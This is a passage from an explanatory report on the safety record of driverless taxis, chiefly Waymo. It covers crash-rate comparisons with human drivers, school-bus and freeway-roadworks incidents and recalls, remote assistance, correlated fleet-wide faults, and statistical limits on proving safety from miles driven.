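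Jang's shares imply that if all Waymo cars had carried passengers, their injury rate would have been about 1.6 times as high, or about 1.04 per million miles. The reduction would then be 72% instead of 82%. The airbag figures also support a large reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which they deployed also fell by 82%.

Empty miles also add traffic. If half of a taxi's miles carry nobody, each mile a passenger travels requires two miles of driving. Waymo's injury crashes, including those on empty miles, come to about 1.3 per million passenger-carrying miles, still 64% below the benchmark for ordinary cars. This comparison is harsh on Waymo, because human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares. Waymo says no public data are good enough to compare its cars with human taxis.

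Fatal crashes are still too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, and at that rate Waymo's cars would have been involved in about six by June 2026. Waymo includes fatal crashes with serious injuries and does not publish a separate rate for them because its mileage is too small for a statistically reliable result.

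According to *Data*, the federal reports of Waymo crashes from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit him and drove off. Waymo's method still counts such a crash against its cars.

Waymo has also reconstructed past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own software on crashes that people had caused, so the results provide little evidence about fatal crashes that only a machine would cause.

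### The same kind of car with a person on board

Comparing driverless cars with ordinary drivers does not show how removing the safety driver affects crash rates. Researchers would need to compare the same car on the same streets, with and without an employee who could take over. No such comparison exists, because Waymo publishes mileage only for cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

The IIHS data show how the crashes differ. Teoh and colleagues recorded which vehicle hit the other in 159 crashes serious enough to count, and whether a driver was on board.

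| Who was supervising | Crashes | Automated car hit the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on board | 105 | 17 (16%) |
| Driver on board | 41 | 1 (2%) |
| Driver on board and remote staff | 12 | 3 (25%) |

In one more crash, it was unknown whether a safety driver was on board. If safety drivers mostly prevent the car from hitting things but cannot stop other people from hitting it, the automated car should do the hitting in a smaller share of crashes when a driver is on board. It did so in 4 of 53 crashes (8%) with a safety driver and in 16% of crashes without one. This difference is consistent with safety drivers preventing some crashes, but with so few cases it could be chance.

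The two groups also differ in other ways. Companies use safety drivers when they test new software or enter a new area, so the supervised cars may have been less capable or driven on less familiar streets. The driverless group contains only Waymo and Cruise cars, while the supervised group includes cars from several companies. A lower share of crashes in which the car hit someone else also doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate of such crashes. A car that brakes awkwardly during testing could be hit from behind more often, which would lower the share without preventing any crashes.

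Waymo's cars can call on remote assistants, so the published record does not show how they would perform with no human help.

### Other operators

Waymo's record is weak evidence of how safe other companies' driverless cars are. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that Waymo is the only operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Without a company's mileage, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate from its crash reports.

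The evidence on Cruise, which ran driverless taxis mainly in San Francisco until October 2023, comes closest to allowing a judgement. Its cars probably crashed more often than the regional average for human drivers. Teoh's team found 32 driverless Cruise crashes in the city that were serious enough to count. At the human rate for the region, 2.40 per million miles, Cruise would have had that many crashes only after more than 13 million miles there. Waymo had driven about 2.5 million miles without a driver in the city by the end of 2023. Cruise could have driven more than Waymo, but five times as much seems unlikely. The regional benchmark is too low for dense city streets, which would explain some of the gap.

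Zoox, which Amazon owns, had ten crashes in the IIHS sample, but all or nearly all of them happened with a driver on board, so they cannot support any conclusion about its driverless cars. Jang found an encouraging result for the companies other than Waymo as a group. Their automated cars rear-ended other vehicles about one-seventh as often as other vehicles rear-ended them. But the interval for that ratio runs from zero to almost one-half, and the ratio does not measure how often the cars crash.

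Tesla's taxis started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS sample had ended, with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. Rides without a monitor came later. Researchers could have compared crash rates with and without a monitor, which Waymo's data don't allow, but only if Tesla published the miles and crashes for each. Tesla's driver-assistance cars are a separate case.

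Baidu runs driverless taxis in Chinese cities, where companies do not report crashes to NHTSA, so comparing them with human drivers would need Chinese crash and mileage data matched by area. Driverless lorries need a different benchmark because they spend most of their time on motorways, which Waymo's results exclude, and because heavy lorries take longer to stop and do more damage in a crash. A good safety record for taxis at 25 miles an hour therefore does not show that lorries are safe at 65.

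Waymo's safety record carries over only partly to a new city or a new version of its software. In his insurance study, Jang points out that each software release can change the risk, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly. He used 648 Waymo crashes to estimate how much weight an insurer should give a city's own record, rather than the average for all cities, when setting a price there. The weight on the city's own record was between 12% and 46%, even in places where Waymo already operated.

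Teoh's team wants NHTSA to require every operator to report its mileage by month and place, and to separate supervised from driverless miles. Researchers could then calculate a crash rate for each company and compare its cars before and after it removed the driver.

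## What happens when a driverless car meets a situation it was not prepared for?

Crash rates such as Waymo's mostly describe ordinary driving, on which engineers have plenty of data. In a rare situation, a driverless car relies on a series of fallbacks. If the software detects that it cannot classify something or predict what will happen next, the car slows down or stops. The car then sends camera images and a question to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path. If that fails, the car makes a safe stop and waits for staff to drive it away or tow it.

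According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came towards a school bus on 12 January 2026 while the bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law required drivers on both sides of the road to stop, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to do so. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, four before the assistant answered and one after. Nobody crashed.

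The software correctly stopped and requested help, and it could have waited safely until the bus left. The human assistant caused the violation, and the NTSB has not yet explained why they answered as they did.

### Who answers the car

Remote assistants help after crashes as well as answering cars' questions. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that an assistant, also in Novi, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

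In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, some of them in the Philippines. The fleet then had about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 for each assistant. The assistants can keep up only if few cars need help at once. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation had raised new concerns about how companies use these workers.

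In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced rules that it adopted on 28 April. The rules set licensing qualifications and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Emergency officials can order a company to move its whole fleet out of an area within two minutes. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reported that companies must also answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds.

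The rules also require companies to report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck. These reports should give outsiders their first regular count of how often a safe stop leaves a car blocking the road, which crash reports leave out.

### When the software does not detect its own error

A car uses none of these fallbacks if its software is confidently wrong. That happened on 2 October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver had hit her, thrown her into the path of the Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and, as programmed for that case, began to pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour, and she suffered serious injuries.

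Pulling over is normally a sensible way to stop safely. It caused harm here because the software did not detect the person under the car. Most human drivers would have known they had just run someone over.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drove Waymo's 271 million miles would have had about three to 27 such crashes. Cruise had driven so few miles that its crash rate probably would not have revealed the flaw beforehand.

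The driving system can also shut down. According to a California State Assembly paper on driverless permits, errors shut down a Pony.ai car's driving system, and the car quickly hit barriers in the road. The company recalled the three affected cars, and the state gave back the company's permit on condition that a safety driver was on board.

### When stopping is itself a hazard

A stopped car can cause a crash or block an ambulance, so engineers also write rules that keep the car moving. Two of Waymo's recalls arose from such rules.

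Waymo's cars were programmed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on. In a second case, Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that cars entered closed freeway lanes partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

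A flooded road posed a similar choice in April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo did not explain in that report why its cars might slow but not stop on faster roads, though the risk of being hit from behind is a plausible reason. Better sensors alone would not have helped, because the software had already detected the danger.

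### When too many cars need help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire cut power to a large part of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes send a confirmation request to a remote assistant. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

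The news aggregator HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that staff had to collect at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. Its account of the school bus in Austin differs from the NTSB's, so these figures need confirmation.

A simple model shows why waiting times can jump so suddenly. The numbers are invented. Suppose that 300 cars share ten assistants, each of whom answers two requests a minute, so together they can answer 20. On a normal day each car needs help once in 100 minutes of driving. That makes three requests a minute, and hardly anybody waits. During a power cut, each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. With the assistants fully occupied, the average wait is

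300 / 20 − 5 = 10 minutes

Each car therefore spends two-thirds of its time stopped, often at a junction. This happens because the company hired only enough assistants for a day when cars need help at different times, even though no car is faulty and each request is reasonable.

### School buses

The Austin incident was one of many. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus. NHTSA told the company that the car had come out of a side street while the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

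Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The rule about priority vehicles was older, but this release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars then began to calculate wrongly that they were blocking school buses. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. By 14 November, the company knew of 12 traffic citations. It sent a correction to the cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled all 3,067 of them. Waymo reported no collisions.

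School officials counted more incidents than Waymo's 12 citations. The Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In one of the Austin cases, a car drove past a school bus while a student was still in the road. Austin officials said that at least five of their cases happened after Waymo told them of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

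Incidents continued in 2026. The Austin district reported a Waymo car passing a bus on a special-needs route two days after the 12 January incident. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another incident on 25 March, when children were boarding.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether a fix was good enough. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the fix. NHTSA kept the total confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

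The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. About eight weeks passed between the first incident and the last installation, and about 35 school weeks passed from then until the query. If the update had halved the weekly number of incidents, about two-thirds of them would still have come after it. The number of cars also grew. Settling the question would require the incident dates and the miles driven, and neither is public.

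### Floods and freeway works

An empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April 2026, according to Traffic Technology Today, and another drove into floodwater on 20 April. After the second incident, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and temporarily restricted driving at times and places where fast roads were likely to flood while engineers worked on the software. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

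Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into planned roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to make its cars respond better to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

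A passenger, Elliot Slade, described one such drive in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. He said the car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it. He and his fiancée thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway, and Waymo gave him three free rides.

Waymo paused freeway rides again and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The new software was meant to recognise roadworks better, give them more priority and slow the car if it might be in them. The company also let remote assistants do more for a car that had entered roadworks. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to Waymo's filing, although Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* and other news reports date the return to July.

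### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to the company's recall filing as reported in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Regulators focused on three cars that entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the Burlingame event to 5 November, so either the two reports describe different groups of three cars or one of the dates is wrong.

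Another driverless car, a Waymo, tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280. Officers were holding back traffic while others cleared debris from the road (a "traffic break"). Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that they had to block the Waymo with their patrol cars and had no contact with the company during the incident. A human driver might also have ignored the officers, but would have known that they were police and wanted him to stay back.

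On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any freeway in the state. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's statement calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the latest entries had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

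Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo is still working on new software for this problem. For now, it is keeping the cars off freeways, so their operating domain no longer includes the situation they handle badly.

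The other recall concerns police hand signals. On 8 May 2026, an officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car's software acted on what its sensors could detect at that moment, whereas a person would have remembered the officer's instruction. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November.

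### Who was hurt

Most of these events created a hazard, meaning a chance of injury, without causing harm. The table separates the two.

| Date | Event | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Cruise car dragged a pedestrian | Serious injuries |
| From September 2025 | Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin and Atlanta | None |
| December 2025 | Waymo cars stopped during the power cut | No injuries; one emergency vehicle reportedly delayed |
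| January 2026 | Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica | Minor injuries |
| April 2026 | Waymo cars drove into floodwater | None; both cars were empty |
| April–May 2026 | 13 Waymo cars entered freeway works | None |
| May 2026 | Waymo car moved off after losing sight of an officer | Collision; reports do not mention injuries |
| October–November 2026 | 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes | None |

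The Santa Monica crash may not belong with the others, because a girl running out between two queued cars is an ordinary danger near a school. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit, but it had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. An attentive driver who saw a line of parents dropping off children might have driven more slowly. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

The harmless events matter because the same error could cause harm in other circumstances. A car that enters closed lanes at speed does no damage if the lanes are empty, but if workers are there, it may kill several of them unless it detects them and stops in time.

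There were 13 entries in spring and 11 in autumn, with no reported collision. If each entry had a one in 100 chance of a collision, the chance of seeing none in 24 would still be 0.99^24, or 79%. Few people would accept that risk. At a pace of 11 incidents in 40 days, there would be about 100 a year, and at that risk roughly one collision a year. We can't even rule out a risk of 12% per entry, since 0.88^24 is still about 5%. The evidence is also weaker than 24 separate trials would provide, because several cars entered the same area on the same day and probably met similar conditions.

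The risk could also be much lower than one in 100. Waymo points out that its cars' sensors for detecting people kept working when the cars drove past school buses. The same sensors might help a car stop before it hit a road worker. The Cruise crash shows that this kind of backup can fail, but that crash involved another company's software and a person the car could no longer see.

Human drivers make these errors too, as the five who passed the bus in Austin show. Before Waymo recalled its cars over school buses, its safety board looked at how often people make the same error, but the company did not include the rate in its filing. Nobody has published comparable rates of entering closed lanes for Waymo and human drivers, so the record shows that the hazard is real but not that it is greater than the one people create.

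Preparing for unfamiliar situations becomes more urgent as fleets drive more miles, because rare errors then happen more often in total, even if the software is slowly improving. The Los Angeles Times found that the number of accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, although the rate per mile fell.

### One flaw in every car

Human drivers make errors largely independently. If one person forgets to stop for a school bus, the driver on the next street is no more likely to forget. But if driverless cars share a fault, a situation that one mishandles will probably cause the others to fail too. For example, the school-bus problem appeared in many cars at once, soon after the same software release.

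This example uses two invented fleets of 1,000 cars. In the first, people drive, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious error on any day, independently of the others. In the second, the cars are driverless and all share one flaw. The flaw has no effect except on one day in 1,000, when conditions across the city trigger it and every car makes a serious error. Both fleets average one serious error a day.

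| | Separate errors | One common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Average errors in ten years | 3,650 | 3,650 |
| Days without an error | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a year without an error | Practically zero | 69% |
| Errors on the worst day in ten years | About 6 | 1,000 |

A city can deal with six errors in a day, but a thousand would overwhelm its ambulances, its hospitals and the company's remote staff. There is a 69% chance that the second fleet would have no errors in its first year, and a regulator who compared the two records would then choose it.

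Real fleets fall between these extremes. For N cars, each with a chance p of an error on a given day, the variance of the daily total, which measures how much it swings around the average, is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors of any two cars, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the cars always fail together. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1 error a day in the first fleet and about 32 in the second. A correlation of only 0.01 would raise it from 1 to 3.3. In a big fleet, a correlation too weak to notice in any pair of cars can make the worst days much worse.

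Waymo's freeway errors were clearly linked. Its filing lists 13 entries into roadworks in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May 2026. If these had been independent events occurring at a constant rate, the chance of seven or more on a particular day would have been about one in 12 million. That figure is too extreme because freeway driving was restricted for part of the period, but even if the cars had used freeways on only half the days, the chance would have been about one in 130,000. According to Potter, Waymo described the November incidents as "largely isolated", but the spring ones were not.

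Some of this clustering comes from the road rather than the software. Badly placed cones can mislead people too, and black ice can send many drivers off the same bend on the same morning. But some drivers know the road, some are cautious, and some see the car ahead go wrong and avoid the same mistake. Cars that all run one program are likely to interpret the cones in the same way.

Trying new software in a few cars before the rest limits the harm a fault can do in a single day, but only if the conditions that trigger the fault occur during the trial. Freeway construction is common enough to come up in a trial, but a citywide power cut probably isn't.

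### One fix for every car

The same uniformity lets a company correct every car with one update. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with chains, gates and similar barriers that the software sometimes failed to detect. Nobody was injured. According to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*, Waymo released an update in November 2024, and all 1,212 affected cars had it by late December. The school-bus correction took 12 days to reach 3,067 cars, and the June freeway update took 13 days to reach 3,871.

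Human drivers can't all be corrected at once, as a fleet can with a software update. Police can fine the five drivers who passed the bus in Austin, but that teaches nothing to the next five. Each new generation of drivers also has to learn the same lessons again, while a software correction can stay in place for as long as engineers keep testing for it. If fixes hold, a fleet eventually stops making each mistake. Waymo's record shows that stopping a mistake is often harder than sending out an update.

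| Problem | Fix | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 | Most incidents NHTSA identified came after the update |
| Flooded roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, 20 April 2026 | Service paused in two states in May |
| Freeway works | Limits on freeway driving and better awareness of closures, from April 2026 | Seven cars entered works on 18 May |
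| Freeway works | Software update, 16–29 June 2026 | 11 incidents in closed lanes, 1 October–9 November |

One reason is that a fix may remove only one of several causes. The November update stopped cars from driving on when they calculated that they were holding up a bus. It could not prevent the 12 January violation, because the car had stopped correctly and a person gave it a wrong answer. Waymo named two possible causes for the freeway entries: failing to recognise roadworks and giving other hazards too much priority. Roadworks also come in many layouts.

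Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December 2025 recall had not fully solved the problem. The query that NHTSA opened in November 2026 may show whether the later incidents came from the original fault, a new one or the remote assistants. It can lead to another recall.

Updates can also introduce faults. Waymo's cars had the rule about priority vehicles before August 2025 without this problem, but a change meant to improve how they predicted other road users caused them to pass school buses because of that rule. The faulty change went out through the same update system that later delivered the correction to every car within two weeks.

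Waymo is still testing on freeways while its engineers work on how its cars handle closed lanes, but it has gone back to putting trained specialists behind the wheel.

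## How much evidence would settle the question?

The amount of evidence needed depends mainly on how rare the event is. Waymo's cars have driven far enough without a driver to compare their injury rates with those of human drivers, but not their death rates. Airliners without pilots have no record.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true rate is r deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)^n, or very nearly e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set that chance to 0.05:

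e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so r ≈ 3/n

If no crashes occur in n miles, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is about 3/n per mile. So someone who drives 100,000 miles without a crash has shown only that their rate is probably below 30 crashes per million miles. The American average is 3.3, counting only crashes that police record.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109 miles, or 275 million, without a death. It would need 64 million miles for 50% confidence, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, and 422 million for 99%.

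Their other calculations allow for deaths during the miles driven. The last column assumes 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026.

| What a fleet wants to show about deaths | Miles needed | Years at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths | 275 million | 1.4 |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 44 |
| Rate 20% below the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 57 |
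| Rate 5% below the human one (80% chance of detecting it) | 215 billion | Over 1,000 |

The numbers grow so quickly because precision depends on how many deaths researchers count. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, and a safer fleet has to drive farther to reach that number. But a large improvement is easier to detect than a small one. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give researchers an 87% chance of showing that it was safer.

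Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo now has more than 4,000 cars, but it reached that mileage by carrying the public, so the evidence came after release. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring them takes far fewer miles, and Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is already very unlikely to be due to chance.

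### The fatal crashes involving Waymo cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles, about a week's driving short of RAND's 275 million. But RAND's figure assumes no deaths, and the cars had already been in two fatal crashes. A third followed in August.

- **San Francisco, 19 January 2025.** A crash involving at least five other vehicles killed one person. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026), a human driver hit the empty Waymo from behind in standstill traffic.
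- **Tempe, Arizona, 14 September 2025.** A motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo, and another car then struck him. By Waymo's account, its car had slowed to 8 mph to turn into a car park.
- **Dallas, 7 August 2026.** An SUV hit a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk and threw him into the opposite lane, where he hit an empty Waymo. Waymo told regulators that its car had detected him and slowed, and was moving at about 5 mph at contact.

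Human drivers appear to have started all three crashes. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) points out that no official finding confirms this. Reyes, a lawyer who seeks clients after such crashes, has a reason to keep the question open, but he is right that the Dallas account is preliminary and that some details come from Waymo.

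There may be a fourth. On 16 November 2026, a speeding car in Phoenix hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction and pushed it into a second Waymo. The speeding driver was in critical condition, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026).

A car can also contribute to a crash without being legally at fault. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit another car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, while Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the rear driver for following too closely. A car that often braked without cause could be in many such crashes and never receive a citation. Unnecessary braking doesn't explain the San Francisco crash, where traffic was already at a standstill, but in Tempe a different turn might have changed the outcome.

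The comparison with human drivers depends on which crashes researchers count. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by June 2026, counting every crash regardless of who caused it. Human drivers would have had about six over the same distance, at the rate IIHS calculated for Waymo's cities. If Waymo's cars had the same fatal crash rate as human drivers, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer. The data are compatible with anything from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 21% more.

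If we count only deaths that a Waymo car caused, the total is apparently zero, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. That is almost the same as the human rate in RAND's calculation, but the comparison is rough because the human rate covers motorcycles, rural roads and freeways, and includes some deaths that no driver caused.

The record therefore makes it unlikely that Waymo's cars cause deaths much more often than American drivers do, but it does not prove that they cause fewer. The large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, though this assumes that the cars' worst failures are related to their ordinary ones.

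### Why miles can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that every mile is an independent trial of the same car under the same conditions, but new software changes the car. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because each release alone has too few for a reliable result. The release that made its cars pass school buses ran across the fleet for about eight weeks. At the 2026 pace, Waymo drives about 31 million miles in that time, so even if a release caused no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be about 9.7 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the human rate.

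Old miles still have some value, because most of the code stays the same. Suppose that each release adds m miles and that past evidence keeps a share k of its value whenever the software changes. The useful total then never exceeds

m / (1 − k)

If a fleet drives 31 million miles between software updates, and 90% of the earlier evidence still counts after each update, the total evidence cannot exceed the equivalent of 310 million miles, however long the fleet drives. If only 50% still counts, the limit is 62 million. Nobody has measured this share, and it must vary between updates, since correcting a map label changes the software less than adding a new method of predicting pedestrians.

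Safety evidence is similarly weaker when applied to a new operating domain. Waymo plans to open in Denver before the end of 2026, but the cities in its safety data get almost no snow. More than 90% of the miles in Jang's insurance study came from three metropolitan areas. Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways, so it provides no evidence for lifting California's freeway ban.

The recorded crashes may also not include the worst kind of crash. Suppose a fault shared across a fleet, such as a faulty update, caused one disaster in every billion miles and killed 100 people each time. That would average ten deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. Yet the fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without such a disaster.

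Shared faults also mean that many miles may amount to a single trial. In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, hundreds of cars met the same problem with the same software. No one was hurt, but that counts as one blackout without an injury, however many junctions the cars crossed. One such trial shows, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of an injury in a blackout is below 95%.

The human death rate used for comparison also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles got safer. That is about 2.4% a year. If the decline continued at that rate, a driverless car that was 20% safer than people today and did not improve would lose its advantage in about nine years, long before its fleet had driven enough miles to prove the original 20%. The decline has not been steady (the rate was 1.12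 in 2015), but a fair test still has to compare each year's driverless cars with the same year's drivers.

### Why airliners are harder

Airliners have about one fatal crash per 19 million flights. By the 3/n rule, pilotless airliners would have to complete 57 million flights without a fatal crash to show that their fatal crash rate was no higher. That is a little over a year and a half of the world's airline traffic. A trial fleet of 100 aircraft, each making five flights a day, would need 312 years to fly that many.

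Concorde shows that a clean but short safety record proves little. The supersonic airliner flew for 24 years without a fatal accident before one crashed near Paris in July 2000, killing 113 people. Because the type had made only about 90,000 flights, that one crash raised its fatal crash rate from zero to the highest of any major jet airliner.

A trial of pilotless airliners would also be hard to start. Driverless cars can be tested first on slow streets, with a safety driver on board, and they can stop when something goes wrong. Pilots could sit in a test airliner too, but if they stepped in during an emergency, the trial would no longer show what the machine would have done alone.

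Testing is even less able to demonstrate that a system meets regulators' limit for individual functions, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. That would take three billion hours without a failure, as much as every airliner in the world flies in 41 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They set a target of one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 computers running it at once, software that just met this target would take 114 years on average to fail once, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate.

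Butler and Finelli also argued that combining several less reliable programs does not avoid the need for an enormous test. If three teams each wrote a program that failed once in 1,000 hours, and the failures were independent, all three programs would fail together once in a billion hours. Testers could check each program's failure rate in a few months, but they could not check that the failures were independent without the enormous test. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote versions of the same program. In 1,255 of a million test cases, at least two versions failed together, far more often than if the errors had been independent.

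Bev Littlewood, of City University in London, and Lorenzo Strigini, of the Italian National Research Council, reached a similar conclusion in 1993 from a different direction, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person who began with no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will survive another s hours is

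t / (t + s)

If s equals t, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. By the same reasoning, Waymo's cars have an even chance of driving another 271 million miles without causing a death, assuming they have caused none so far.

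The papers argue that testing cannot show how safe airliners' software is at that level, so confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the development process. Neither paper says that the software is unsafe. Regulators know from decades of experience that the combination of pilots and software works, even when nobody knows the software's failure rate. Removing the pilots would make part of that experience irrelevant.

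### Counting near misses

Near-crashes happen more often than crashes, so researchers can measure their rate sooner. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute put cameras and sensors in 100 cars and followed them for about two million miles. It recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. The uncertainty in the rate is about 24% either way for 69 events and about 7% for 761. In 2010, Feng Guo and colleagues found that analysing the near-crashes in these data generally identified the same dangers as analysing the crashes, but tended to underestimate how much a danger raised the risk.

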